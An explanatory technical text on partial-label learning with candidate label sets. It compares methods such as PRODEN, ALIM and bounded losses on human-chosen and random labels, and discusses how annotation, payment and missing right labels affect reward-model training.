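Wang and colleagues compared 27 methods across their benchmark. The table gives the percentage accuracy of seven of them on the photographs, with two kinds of network. ABLE and DIRK are designed for cases where the wrong labels depend on the example. ABS-GCE is a version of the average loss that limits the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability.

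| Method | Aggregate, ResNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Aggregate, DenseNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 86.0 | 75.0 | 80.9 | 72.7 |
| Set-level loss | 80.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 | 68.8 |
| Leveraged weighted loss | 55.3 | 60.2 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| PiCO | 79.2 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 71.8 |
| ABLE | 85.9 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| DIRK | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| ABS-GCE | 74.2 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 73.3 |

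PRODEN, DIRK, ABLE and ABS-GCE each came first in one column. DIRK's lead of about four points on Vaguest disappeared when the network changed. PRODEN was within 0.6 points of the best method in three of the four columns, which is a strong result for a simple method from 2020.

The methods rank quite differently here than on randomly added labels. In the 2023 comparison by Chen and colleagues, PiCO beat PRODEN on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 points, and the leveraged weighted loss was 1.6 points behind PRODEN. With label sets chosen by people and a ResNet, PRODEN beats PiCO by 6.8 points on Aggregate and the leveraged weighted loss by about 31. The studies also differ in how they trained and tuned the networks, so the type of label may not explain the whole reversal. But this is direct evidence that results on random labels don't predict results on labels people chose.

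PRODEN also beats the set-level loss in all four columns, by 2.7 to 5.3 points, so its earlier advantage on artificial sets also appears on sets named by people.

For most of these methods, a missing right label did more harm than extra wrong ones. The pooled sets contain about 3.9 wrong labels per image and the Vaguest sets about 2.7, yet PRODEN with a ResNet scored 11 points lower on the Vaguest sets. The leveraged weighted loss and ABS-GCE, however, did better on the Vaguest sets.

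### Tuning without the right labels

A developer who has only marked sets also needs a way to choose settings such as the learning rate. Wang and colleagues point out that most studies of partial-label learning use correctly labelled examples for this, although the field assumes such examples don't exist. In a pilot experiment, many methods improved more when those examples were used for training than when they were used to choose settings.

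Their alternative is the covering rate, which is 1 minus the set error on held-out examples. If coverage holds and every wrong label has the same probability c of entering a set, then

covering rate = accuracy + c · (1 − accuracy)

A model with a higher expected covering rate is then more accurate. For example, the accuracy is 0.8 when c = 0.4 and the covering rate is 0.88.

They also tried a second measure, approximated accuracy, which gives partial credit. If the top label is in the set, the model's score is that label's share of the set's total probability. In the running example, the mark {A, B} contains the top response, A, so the covering rate is 1 and approximated accuracy is 5/7. A model that gave A a probability of 0.98 and B 0.01 would score 0.99, whether or not A was right. The measure can therefore reward overconfidence and is valid only if the model's probabilities are valid.

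The covering rate, the simpler measure, did better in practice. For PRODEN on Vaguest with a ResNet, settings selected by covering rate reached 75.0% accuracy, while those selected by approximated accuracy reached 68.5%. Selection with the right labels, which allowed one check at the end of each training run, gave 74.8%. This is encouraging because both of the conditions in the formula fail on these data. A reward model developer could similarly check how often the highest-scoring response is one the annotator marked, although this wouldn't show whether the other marked responses also score well.

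Rankings of methods can depend on experimental details, even on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues show that two earlier papers ranked the same methods differently on two face-naming datasets, despite using identical implementations and networks. They suspect that the papers used different settings, preprocessing and data splits.

### Paying people to mark more than one

A worker who earns one cent for ten photographs has little reason to consider a second label, because one click pays the same as three and is faster. The average of 1.42 labels may therefore reflect the payment as much as the workers' certainty. Wang and colleagues report only one rate of pay, so we can't separate the effect of payment from that of certainty in their data.

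A developer who knows the right answer for some of the examples could use them to reward honest doubt. Suppose a worker thinks a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.6, a dog with probability 0.3 and a deer with probability 0.1. On photographs with known answers, the developer pays a bonus of five cents if the set contains the right label and deducts one cent for every label in it. The worker's expected bonus is

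- {cat}: 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2.0 cents
- {cat, dog}: 5 × 0.9 − 2 = 2.5 cents
- {cat, dog, deer}: 5 × 1 − 3 = 2.0 cents

The best answer is {cat, dog}. Adding a label raises the expected bonus by five cents times its probability and costs one cent, so the worker does best to mark every label with a probability above 1/5. An unmarked label is therefore one the worker considers less than 20% likely. Without the deduction, the worker would do best to mark as many labels as the interface allowed.

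This scheme assumes that workers can't tell which photographs have known answers, that they care about their average earnings, and that they have at least a rough sense of their own uncertainty. It also needs a floor on payments, because a wrong set would otherwise cost the worker money.

A developer who pays annotators to mark acceptable responses has to score each mark separately, because several may be right. The developer could add one cent for each marked response that an expert also accepts and deduct one cent for each that the expert rejects. Annotators would then expect to gain by marking any response they think the expert is more than 50% likely to accept. That suits a prompt about drug doses. For a poem, it would reward annotators for guessing the expert's taste instead of reporting their own, which would hide the disagreement that sets of marked responses can reveal.

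### How much does each question yield?

More informative answers are only worthwhile if the extra information justifies the extra time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for a system that learns to classify words as positive or negative, using three kinds of question. The first asks the annotator to label one word. The second shows several words and asks the annotator to select the most positive or most negative one and label it. The third asks the annotator to rank all the words shown and identify the last one in the ranking that is still positive.

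A question with N possible answers can yield at most log₂ N bits of information. With four words on the screen, the second question has eight possible answers, and the third has 120 (24 orders times five positions for the cut-off). The last column below multiplies the number of questions by the expected time for each.

| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
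|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Select one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four and mark the cut-off | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

The number of questions falls by factors of 2.8 and 6.9, almost exactly in proportion to the maximum number of bits. (The paper's summary gives about 4.3 bits for ranking, which doesn't match its formula.) Ranking needs the fewest questions, but selecting takes slightly less time overall because each question is much faster to answer. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues let their algorithm choose questions by expected bits per second, learning time fell by more than 57% compared with asking only for labels.

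The times come from a study with crowd workers, but the learning runs used simulated annotators whose answers followed recorded human word scores. The simulation may overstate how well the richer questions work if real annotators get tired or rank carelessly after a few hundred of them.

The label in the second question records whether the selected word is positive or negative, which a comparison alone does not show. In one example, the most positive word in the list is "bad", so the annotator selects it and then labels it negative.

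The study did not ask people to mark every positive word in a group of four. Such a question has 16 possible answers, so it could provide up to four bits, the same as four separate labels. If it were as useful as four labels, the learner would need about 330 such questions, and marking would take less total time than selecting if each question took less than about nine seconds. The ranking question already includes these marks, because its cut-off divides the words into positive and negative. It takes 17.3 seconds, compared with 17.5 for four separate labels, so it also provides the order of the four words in no extra time.

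Reading would take most of an annotator's time when the responses come from a language model. Four responses of 300 words each take five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An annotator who has read all four to choose a winner could mark the acceptable ones in a few more seconds. But an annotator paid a flat rate could save several minutes by marking the first good response and not reading the other three.

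## What happens when the right label is not in the set?

An annotator who marks only the first good response may leave the best one unmarked. If only one response can be correct, every response in the set is then wrong, and none of the weighting rules described so far can correct this. Research on noisy partial-label learning covers such sets, but its experiments are on image classification, and in most of them a program removed right labels at random. The reward-model cases below are therefore worked examples rather than findings.

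In *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021) say they were the first to propose a setting in which the set may lack the right label. They call the probability of this the unreliability rate. Their team includes everyone who wrote PRODEN, which assumes that this rate is zero.

### How the right response goes missing

The remedies depend on why the label is missing, and especially on whether the same error recurs across similar prompts.

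| Cause | Reward-model case | Pattern of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The annotator overlooks C, a correct answer near the bottom of the screen | Mostly scattered |
| No acceptable response | All four responses give a wrong drug dose, but the interface requires a mark | Concentrated on prompts that are hard for the language model |
| A shared misconception | Annotators believe a popular myth and reject the response that corrects it | Repeated on every prompt about the myth |
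| Intersection of sets | The developer keeps only the responses that all five annotators marked | More frequent with more annotators |
| Different standards | One annotator accepts only short answers and another only detailed ones | Tied to the annotator, with no single right response |

The second cause differs from the others because no choice of marks could have produced a correct set. He, Feng and Yang (2023), in *Partial-label Learning with Mixed Closed-set and Open-set Out-of-candidate Examples*, illustrate the difference with an annotator who can choose from wolf, cat, retriever and husky but has never heard of huskies. The annotator marks wolf and retriever for a photograph of a husky, leaving out the right label even though it is on the list. For a photograph of a tiger, the annotator marks cat and retriever, but tiger isn't on the list.

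### Combining several annotators

Suppose five annotators each include the right response 95% of the time and each wrong response 20% of the time, all independently. The developer can choose how many annotators must include a response before it enters the combined set.

| Rule | Right response in the set | A given wrong response in the set |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's set | 95% | 20% |
| Marked by all five (intersection) | 77% | 0.03% |
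| Marked by at least three | 99.9% | 6% |
| Marked by at least one (union) | Almost 100% | 67% |

The intersection loses the right response on nearly a quarter of prompts, since 0.95⁵ = 0.77. The union almost never loses it, but on average includes two of the three wrong responses. This raises the ambiguity degree g from 0.2 to 0.67, so the number of examples that suffice, which is proportional to 1/(1 − g), grows by a factor of 2.4. Keeping responses marked by at least three of the five annotators retains the right response more often than a single annotator does and includes fewer wrong ones, so a developer with five annotators has little reason to use the intersection or the union.

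These figures assume that annotators' misses are independent. If the average miss rate is still 5% but each annotator misses the right response on 45.5% of the hardest tenth of prompts and 0.5% of the rest, the union misses it on about 0.2% of prompts, compared with one in three million under independence. If all five annotators share a misconception that affects 5% of prompts, every rule in the table covers the right response at most 95% of the time, and adding more annotators with the same misconception doesn't help.

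### What a missing label does to the scores

Suppose C is the right response in the running example, but the annotator marked {A, B}. As shown earlier, all three candidate-set losses lower C's score by 0.2 in the first step. After ten steps, C's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.047 with the average loss, 0.040 with the set-level loss and 0.026 with the minimum loss.

Disambiguation can't repair this, because it only divides weight among the members of the set. Even if other prompts had taught the model to give C, the right answer, a probability of 0.7, PRODEN would give it a weight of zero here, and this example would lower its score by 0.7. A higher probability would lead to a larger reduction.

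In a reward model, the error also affects scores on other prompts. If C was the only response that admitted it could not find a source, the model learns to give such admissions lower scores.

Many methods assign zero probability to every label outside the set. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Tuning Vision-Language Models with Candidate Labels by Prompt Alignment*, do this when adapting a model that matches images with text, because such a label "can never be the ground-truth label". Si, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Appeal*, try to correct a learner that has settled on the wrong candidate. They observed on the faces from *Lost* that once the learner's confidence in a wrong candidate starts to rise, it seldom falls again. They therefore add a second classifier that learns which labels an example should not have, using the labels outside the set, which they call inherently accurate. If the right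 label is outside the set, the second classifier learns to rule it out and reinforces the error.

The assumption that each candidate set contains the right label is still common. *PaSta* (2026) builds candidate sets from unreliable labels on the nodes of a graph and makes this assumption in its problem definition.

### Giving unmarked responses some weight

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *ALIM*, replace the zero with a reduced weight. They multiply the model's probability for each label outside the set by a factor m between 0 and 1, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1:

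w(j) = p(j) / T for members of the set, and w(j) = m · p(j) / T for all other labels

Here T is the total before rescaling. At m = 0, the weights are PRODEN's. At m = 1, they equal the model's own probabilities, so the example contributes no gradient.

At m = 0.5, the weights for A to D in the running example are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 before rescaling. Dividing by their sum, 0.85, gives 0.59, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06. C's score falls by 0.08 in the first step instead of 0.2.

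C's score still falls for any m below 1, because the total T is larger than m, which makes w(C) smaller than p(C). This version of ALIM limits the damage from a bad set but can't undo it using that set alone. C recovers only if other examples raise its score faster than this example lowers it.

A second version gives all the weight to the label with the largest w. At m = 0.5, it overrides the annotator and selects C only if the model gives C more than twice the probability of every marked response. An untrained model's probabilities give no reason to override the annotator, so ALIM uses only the marked responses for the first 20 to 140 passes through the data.

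The factor has a meaning in terms of probability. Xu and colleagues derive it as the chance of seeing this set if a particular label outside it is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if a particular member is right. Suppose annotators always mark two of four responses, and they include the right one with probability c. If all the pairs that contain it are equally likely, and so are all the pairs that lack it, then

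m = (1 − c) / c

If 95% of the sets contain the right response, m should be 0.05, and m = 0.5 is correct only if a third of the sets miss it. The derivation allows a different m for each example, but ALIM uses one value for the whole dataset. If annotators included the right response on only 40% of prompts about a popular myth, m should be 1.5 on those prompts, so the learner should give unmarked responses more weight than marked ones. A value suited to the rest of the data would be far too small for these prompts.

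ALIM can also set m automatically, given an estimate of the share of sets that lack the right label. For each example, it divides the highest probability among labels in the set by the highest probability among labels outside it, which gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in the running example. If the estimated share is 10%, it sets m so that 10% of examples have a ratio below m. The second version of ALIM overrules the annotator on exactly these examples, so the estimate determines how many sets it overrules.

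### Results with labels removed at random

Xu and colleagues tested ALIM on CIFAR-10 by adding each wrong label to an example's set with a fixed probability. In a chosen share of examples, they then swapped the right label for a random one from outside the set. The table gives accuracies in per cent when the fixed probability was 0.5. PiCO+ extends PiCO to sets that may lack the right label, and the ALIM results use the second version of ALIM, which is built on PiCO.

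| Method | 10% missing | 20% missing | 30% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN-style method | 72.5 | 59.7 | 49.7 |
| PiCO | 88.1 | 82.4 | 68.8 |
| PiCO+ | 91.1 | 89.7 | 84.1 |
| ALIM | 92.7 | 91.8 | 89.8 |
| ALIM with mixup | 95.2 | 93.9 | 92.3 |

ALIM's advantage over PiCO grows from 4.6 points to 21 as the right label is missing from more sets, as expected of a remedy for missing labels. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their label weights, adds about two more points. It also helps PiCO+, and the paper attributes a large part of the overall improvement to it rather than to new models. On CIFAR-100, the version that spreads weight across labels did better than the one that picks a single label, probably because picking one label out of 100 is more often wrong.

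### When most annotators are wrong

All of these sets lost their right labels at random, which favors ALIM. But suppose there are 100 nearly identical prompts where response A repeats a myth and response C corrects it. Seventy annotators mark only C, and thirty mark only A. PRODEN has no effect on one-member sets, so the model settles at probabilities of 0.7 for C and 0.3 for A.

ALIM with m = 0.5 then gives C a weight of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15) = 0.82 in the seventy correct sets and 0.35/(0.35 + 0.3) = 0.54 in the thirty wrong ones. If the model's probability for C moves to the average of these weights after each round, it rises to 0.74, then 0.77, then 0.80, and continues towards 1. The version that picks a single label reaches 1 in one round, because C has the largest weight in all 100 sets.

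If seventy annotators believe the myth instead, the arithmetic is the same with A and C exchanged. ALIM then raises A towards 1 and overrides the thirty annotators who were right. PRODEN would have left C at 0.3, so ALIM worsens the effect of a shared misconception.

The same thing happens if neither group is wrong. Suppose A is a short answer and C a detailed one, and people differ in which they accept. ALIM would treat the smaller group's marks as errors and remove that group's preference from the model. Before applying such a correction, a developer needs to know whether people disagree about facts or standards. If they disagree about standards, it makes more sense to record who gave each mark and train the model on the share of people who accept each response.

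### Losses with an upper limit

A second approach limits how much influence a single bad set can have. The usual log loss has no upper limit. If the model gives a marked label a probability of 0.01, the loss on that label is 4.6, and it continues to grow as the probability approaches zero. Lv and colleagues average bounded losses over the set instead. The simplest of these is the mean absolute error (MAE), which can't exceed 2:

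MAE loss for label j = 2 · (1 − p(j))

The MAE loss, averaged over a set S, is 2 − 2 · p(S)/|S|, where p(S) is the set's total probability and |S| is the number of members. Like the set-level loss, this average depends on the members' probabilities only through their total. Its gradient is the set-level gradient multiplied by 2 · p(S)/|S|, which equals p(S) for a set of two.

In the running example, p(S) = 0.7, so every change in the scores is 70% of what it would be under the set-level loss. A rises by 0.15 and B by 0.06, while C falls by 0.14. So with MAE, Lv and colleagues' method still widens A's lead over B, although they present it as treating all candidates equally.

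MAE helps when the model gives the set a very low probability. If other examples have raised C's probability to 0.97 and left 0.01 for each of the other responses, p(S) is 0.02. The set-level loss would lower C's score by 0.97 in one step, while MAE would lower it by 0.02. A set that omits the right label therefore barely changes a model that is already confident in that label, and training does not require identifying which sets are bad.

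The multiplier has a cost, because a small p(S) can also mean that the model has not learned the example yet. At the start of training with ten classes, a set of three labels has a total probability of about 0.3, so the multiplier is only 0.2. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise:

GCE loss for label j = (1 − p(j)^q) / q

At q = 1, it is half the MAE loss, and as q approaches 0, it approaches the log loss.

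Lv and colleagues prove when such losses still lead to the best classifier. The proof is cleanest for losses like MAE, whose sum over all labels is constant. The right label must dominate, meaning that it belongs to the sets more often than any wrong label, with each set counted in inverse proportion to its size. How much noise this allows depends on the kind of error:

- If sets are drawn uniformly, any given wrong label appears in about half of them, so fewer than half of the sets may lack the right one.
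- If annotators start from a wrong label chosen at random and then add others uniformly, up to 75% of them may do so with four labels and up to 90% with ten. The wrong starting labels are spread so thinly that none of them overtakes the right one.
- If the annotators who go wrong all start from the same wrong label, fewer than half may do so.

The proof also assumes that errors depend only on the right label and not on the example. Errors that cluster on hard prompts violate this assumption. Among prompts about one myth, for example, the wrong answer may dominate, and the bounded loss then discounts the few correct sets as if they were errors.

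In the 2021 experiments, a program replaced the right label with a random one in 30% of CIFAR-10 examples, then added further candidates with a probability of 0.1 each. With a convolutional network, averaging the log loss gave an accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 68.9% for MAE and 71.7% for GCE. Without the replacements, the accuracies were 72.8%, 86.7% and 82.7%, so the bounded losses, MAE and GCE, also helped when the right label was always in the set.

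On the same noisy sets, PRODEN reached 73.1% at the pass with the best validation accuracy but only 64.6% after the full run. Networks memorise exceptions late in training, including sets without the right label. Training with MAE for the first 20 passes and then switching to PRODEN raised the result to 76.0%, about the same as a bounded average loss with early stopping (76.7%). Stopping early and changing the loss at the start add little computation, and neither requires an estimate of how many labels are missing.

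### Finding the unreliable sets

Other methods try to identify the bad sets and treat them differently. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Unreliable Partial Label Learning with Recursive Separation*, repeatedly divide the training data into a reliable and an unreliable part. They then learn from the unreliable part with semi-supervised learning, which can use examples without labels. *Robust Representation Learning for Unreliable Partial Label Learning* (2023) corrects a set using the candidate sets of the most similar images.

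He and colleagues check whether the right label is missing from the set and whether it is on the full list of labels at all. For each example, they calculate the smallest log loss among the labels in the set and the smallest among the other labels. In the running example, these are 0.69 for {A, B} and 1.61 for {C, D}, so the right label appears to be in the set. If training moved the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the losses would be 2.30 and 0.36, which suggests that the right label is outside the set. The method then disambiguates in reverse, dividing the weight between C and D and giving none to A or B. With PRODEN's formula, C would get 0.875.

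They use the minimum loss because the average can be high even when one label is a clear favourite. In the second case, the average loss over C and D is 1.33 even though the model gives C a fairly high probability, and the average would be higher still with more labels outside the set. They also average the model's outputs over several passes so that a single unstable prediction doesn't determine the result.

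If both numbers are large, no label fits, and the right one is probably not on the list. The paper ranks examples by the sum of the two numbers, which works only if the method first removes the examples with a clear answer. If the model gives A a probability of 0.97 and the other three responses 0.01 each, the sum is 4.64. That ranks above an example where all four responses get 0.25, which has a sum of only 2.77. Ranking by the smaller of the two numbers would avoid this problem, since it is 0.03 in the first case and 1.39 in the second.

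When an image's right label isn't in the candidate set, the method assigns it random labels from that set and changes them during training to keep the network from memorising anything about the image. This is reasonable for an animal classifier if the image shows an animal it will never have to name. But a reward model has to recognise prompts on which every response is bad, and random labels would raise the scores of bad responses. ALIM and the other methods that divide one unit of weight among the listed responses have the same limitation, because they have to assign the weight even when every response is bad.

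Selection methods have the same weakness as ALIM. They look for sets that disagree with a model trained on those same sets. Scattered errors stand out because they contradict the pattern in similar examples. But when annotators share a misconception, their errors form a pattern that the model learns early. The loss on those sets becomes small, and the method classifies them as reliable.

### Widening and narrowing the sets

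A developer could also protect against missing labels by adding candidates. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning*, do this for single labels that may be wrong. They form a set from the given label and the model's current top prediction, and treat all other labels as ruled out. In the running example, if an annotator marked only B and the model ranked A first, the set would be {A, B}. This would not help if C were right, because C enters the set only once the model ranks it first.

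Adding more of the model's top predictions to the set made the right label harder to identify, and test accuracy fell. With several annotators, a rule such as accepting any response that three out of five marked widens the set on better evidence, because people have judged each added response acceptable.

*Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning* (2025) does the opposite and removes candidates to make disambiguation easier. It trains a classifier, uses conformal prediction to calculate a set of plausible labels for each example, deletes any candidate outside that set, and trains again. It calibrates these sets with the classifier's own predictions because the right labels are unknown. The paper argues that the sets stay valid for the right label, but valid sets can still miss it. If each of five rounds removed the right label from 5% of candidate sets, the total loss could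 reach 25%, much as it can when a developer intersects five annotators' sets. A classifier that has learned a shared misconception would also supply wrong labels for the calibration.

### Tests on sets that people chose

These methods have mostly been tested on artificial errors, but in a 2025 comparison Wang and colleagues tested three of them on photographs labelled by crowd workers. On the Vaguest sets, about a sixth of which lack the right class, the three methods scored 65.5% (ALIM), 61.6% (PiCO+) and 74.6% (FREDIS) with a ResNet. PRODEN, which has no mechanism for handling missing labels, scored 75.0%. All three also scored below PRODEN with a DenseNet.

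Missing labels can't be the main reason for ALIM's poor result. On the Aggregate sets, where almost no labels are missing, it scored 63.5%, 22 points below PRODEN. Tuning explains only part of the gap. Xu and colleagues chose ALIM's settings using correctly labelled examples, while these figures come from settings chosen by covering rate, which favours models whose answers stay inside the marked sets. But when Wang and colleagues used the right labels to choose both the settings and the stopping point, ALIM still trailed PRODEN on Vaguest, with 70.6% against 76.9%.

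A possible explanation is that people's wrong candidates follow patterns, unlike randomly added ones. A model can learn to assign high probability to a wrong label that workers often add, and ALIM lets that label receive weight even on examples whose candidate sets exclude it. This is a guess, since the two studies also differed in other training details.

The bounded losses had mixed results. The GCE version, ABS-GCE, matched PRODEN on Vaguest but scored well below it on Aggregate, so it seems worth using only when many labels are missing. MAE, which has the best theoretical guarantee, scored between 54% and 57% in all four tests. The small gradients described above may be the reason, because a loss that reduces the influence of sets that conflict with the model's predictions also slows learning from sets the model does not yet fit.

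### How many right labels are missing?

Several of these methods require the share of sets that lack the right label. ALIM uses it to set m automatically, and the method from He and colleagues requires the proportion of examples to select. You can't work out this share from the sets alone. If annotators mark two responses on each of 1,000 prompts, the records look the same whether the right response is in all 1,000 sets or only 800.

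Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the share of sets that lack the right label with cross-validation or a Gaussian mixture model. The mixture model fits overlapping bell curves to the losses on individual examples, which can separate a low-loss group from a high-loss one. The size of the high-loss group is the estimate. This requires sets with missing labels to have higher losses. They probably will if 100 of the 1,000 sets have scattered errors, but if the 100 errors all concern the same myth, the reward model can learn to predict them, so their losses will be low and the estimate could be close to zero.

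Having two annotators label each prompt gives a partial check on whether their sets include the right response. Suppose exactly one response is right. If one annotator marks {A, B} and the other marks {C}, at least one of them has missed it. If the two sets do not overlap on 8% of prompts, the annotators' average miss rate is at least 4%. It could be much higher, because this check doesn't detect prompts where both made the same mistake. If annotators are instead naming every response they find acceptable, sets that do not overlap may only reflect different standards.

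The only direct way to measure how often the right response is missing is to have an expert check a sample of prompts. Suppose an expert reviews 300 randomly chosen prompts and finds that 15 sets lack the right response. The estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of about 2.5 points either way. The expert should record the kind of prompt behind each miss, because 15 unrelated slips and 15 repetitions of one myth need different remedies. A misconception that affects 1% of prompts would appear only about three times in such a sample, and has a 5% chance of not appearing at all. Developers can improve those odds by checking more of the prompts on which errors are likely or harmful, such as those that ask for sources or doses. The expert must also have better information than the annotators, and can detect invented sources, for example, only by looking them up.

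A "none of these" option covers prompts on which every response is bad. *Learning from Stochastic Labels* (2023) uses one in classification, where the annotator sees a few of the possible labels and either picks one or answers "None". The paper derives an unbiased estimate of the classification loss from these answers. If the annotator sees three of ten classes, "None" means that the right label is one of the other seven. With four responses from a language model, it means only that those four are unacceptable, since there is no list of all the other possible responses. Training on a separate verdict for each response can still use this answer to lower all four scores.

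Annotators have no reason to use this option when they wrongly believe that a response is good. For those cases, a developer could adapt the yes-or-no question from *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning*. A second annotator would see only the unmarked responses, C and D, and say whether the best answer is one of them. This would catch many slips with little extra work, but it would miss misconceptions that both annotators share unless the second could check the facts.
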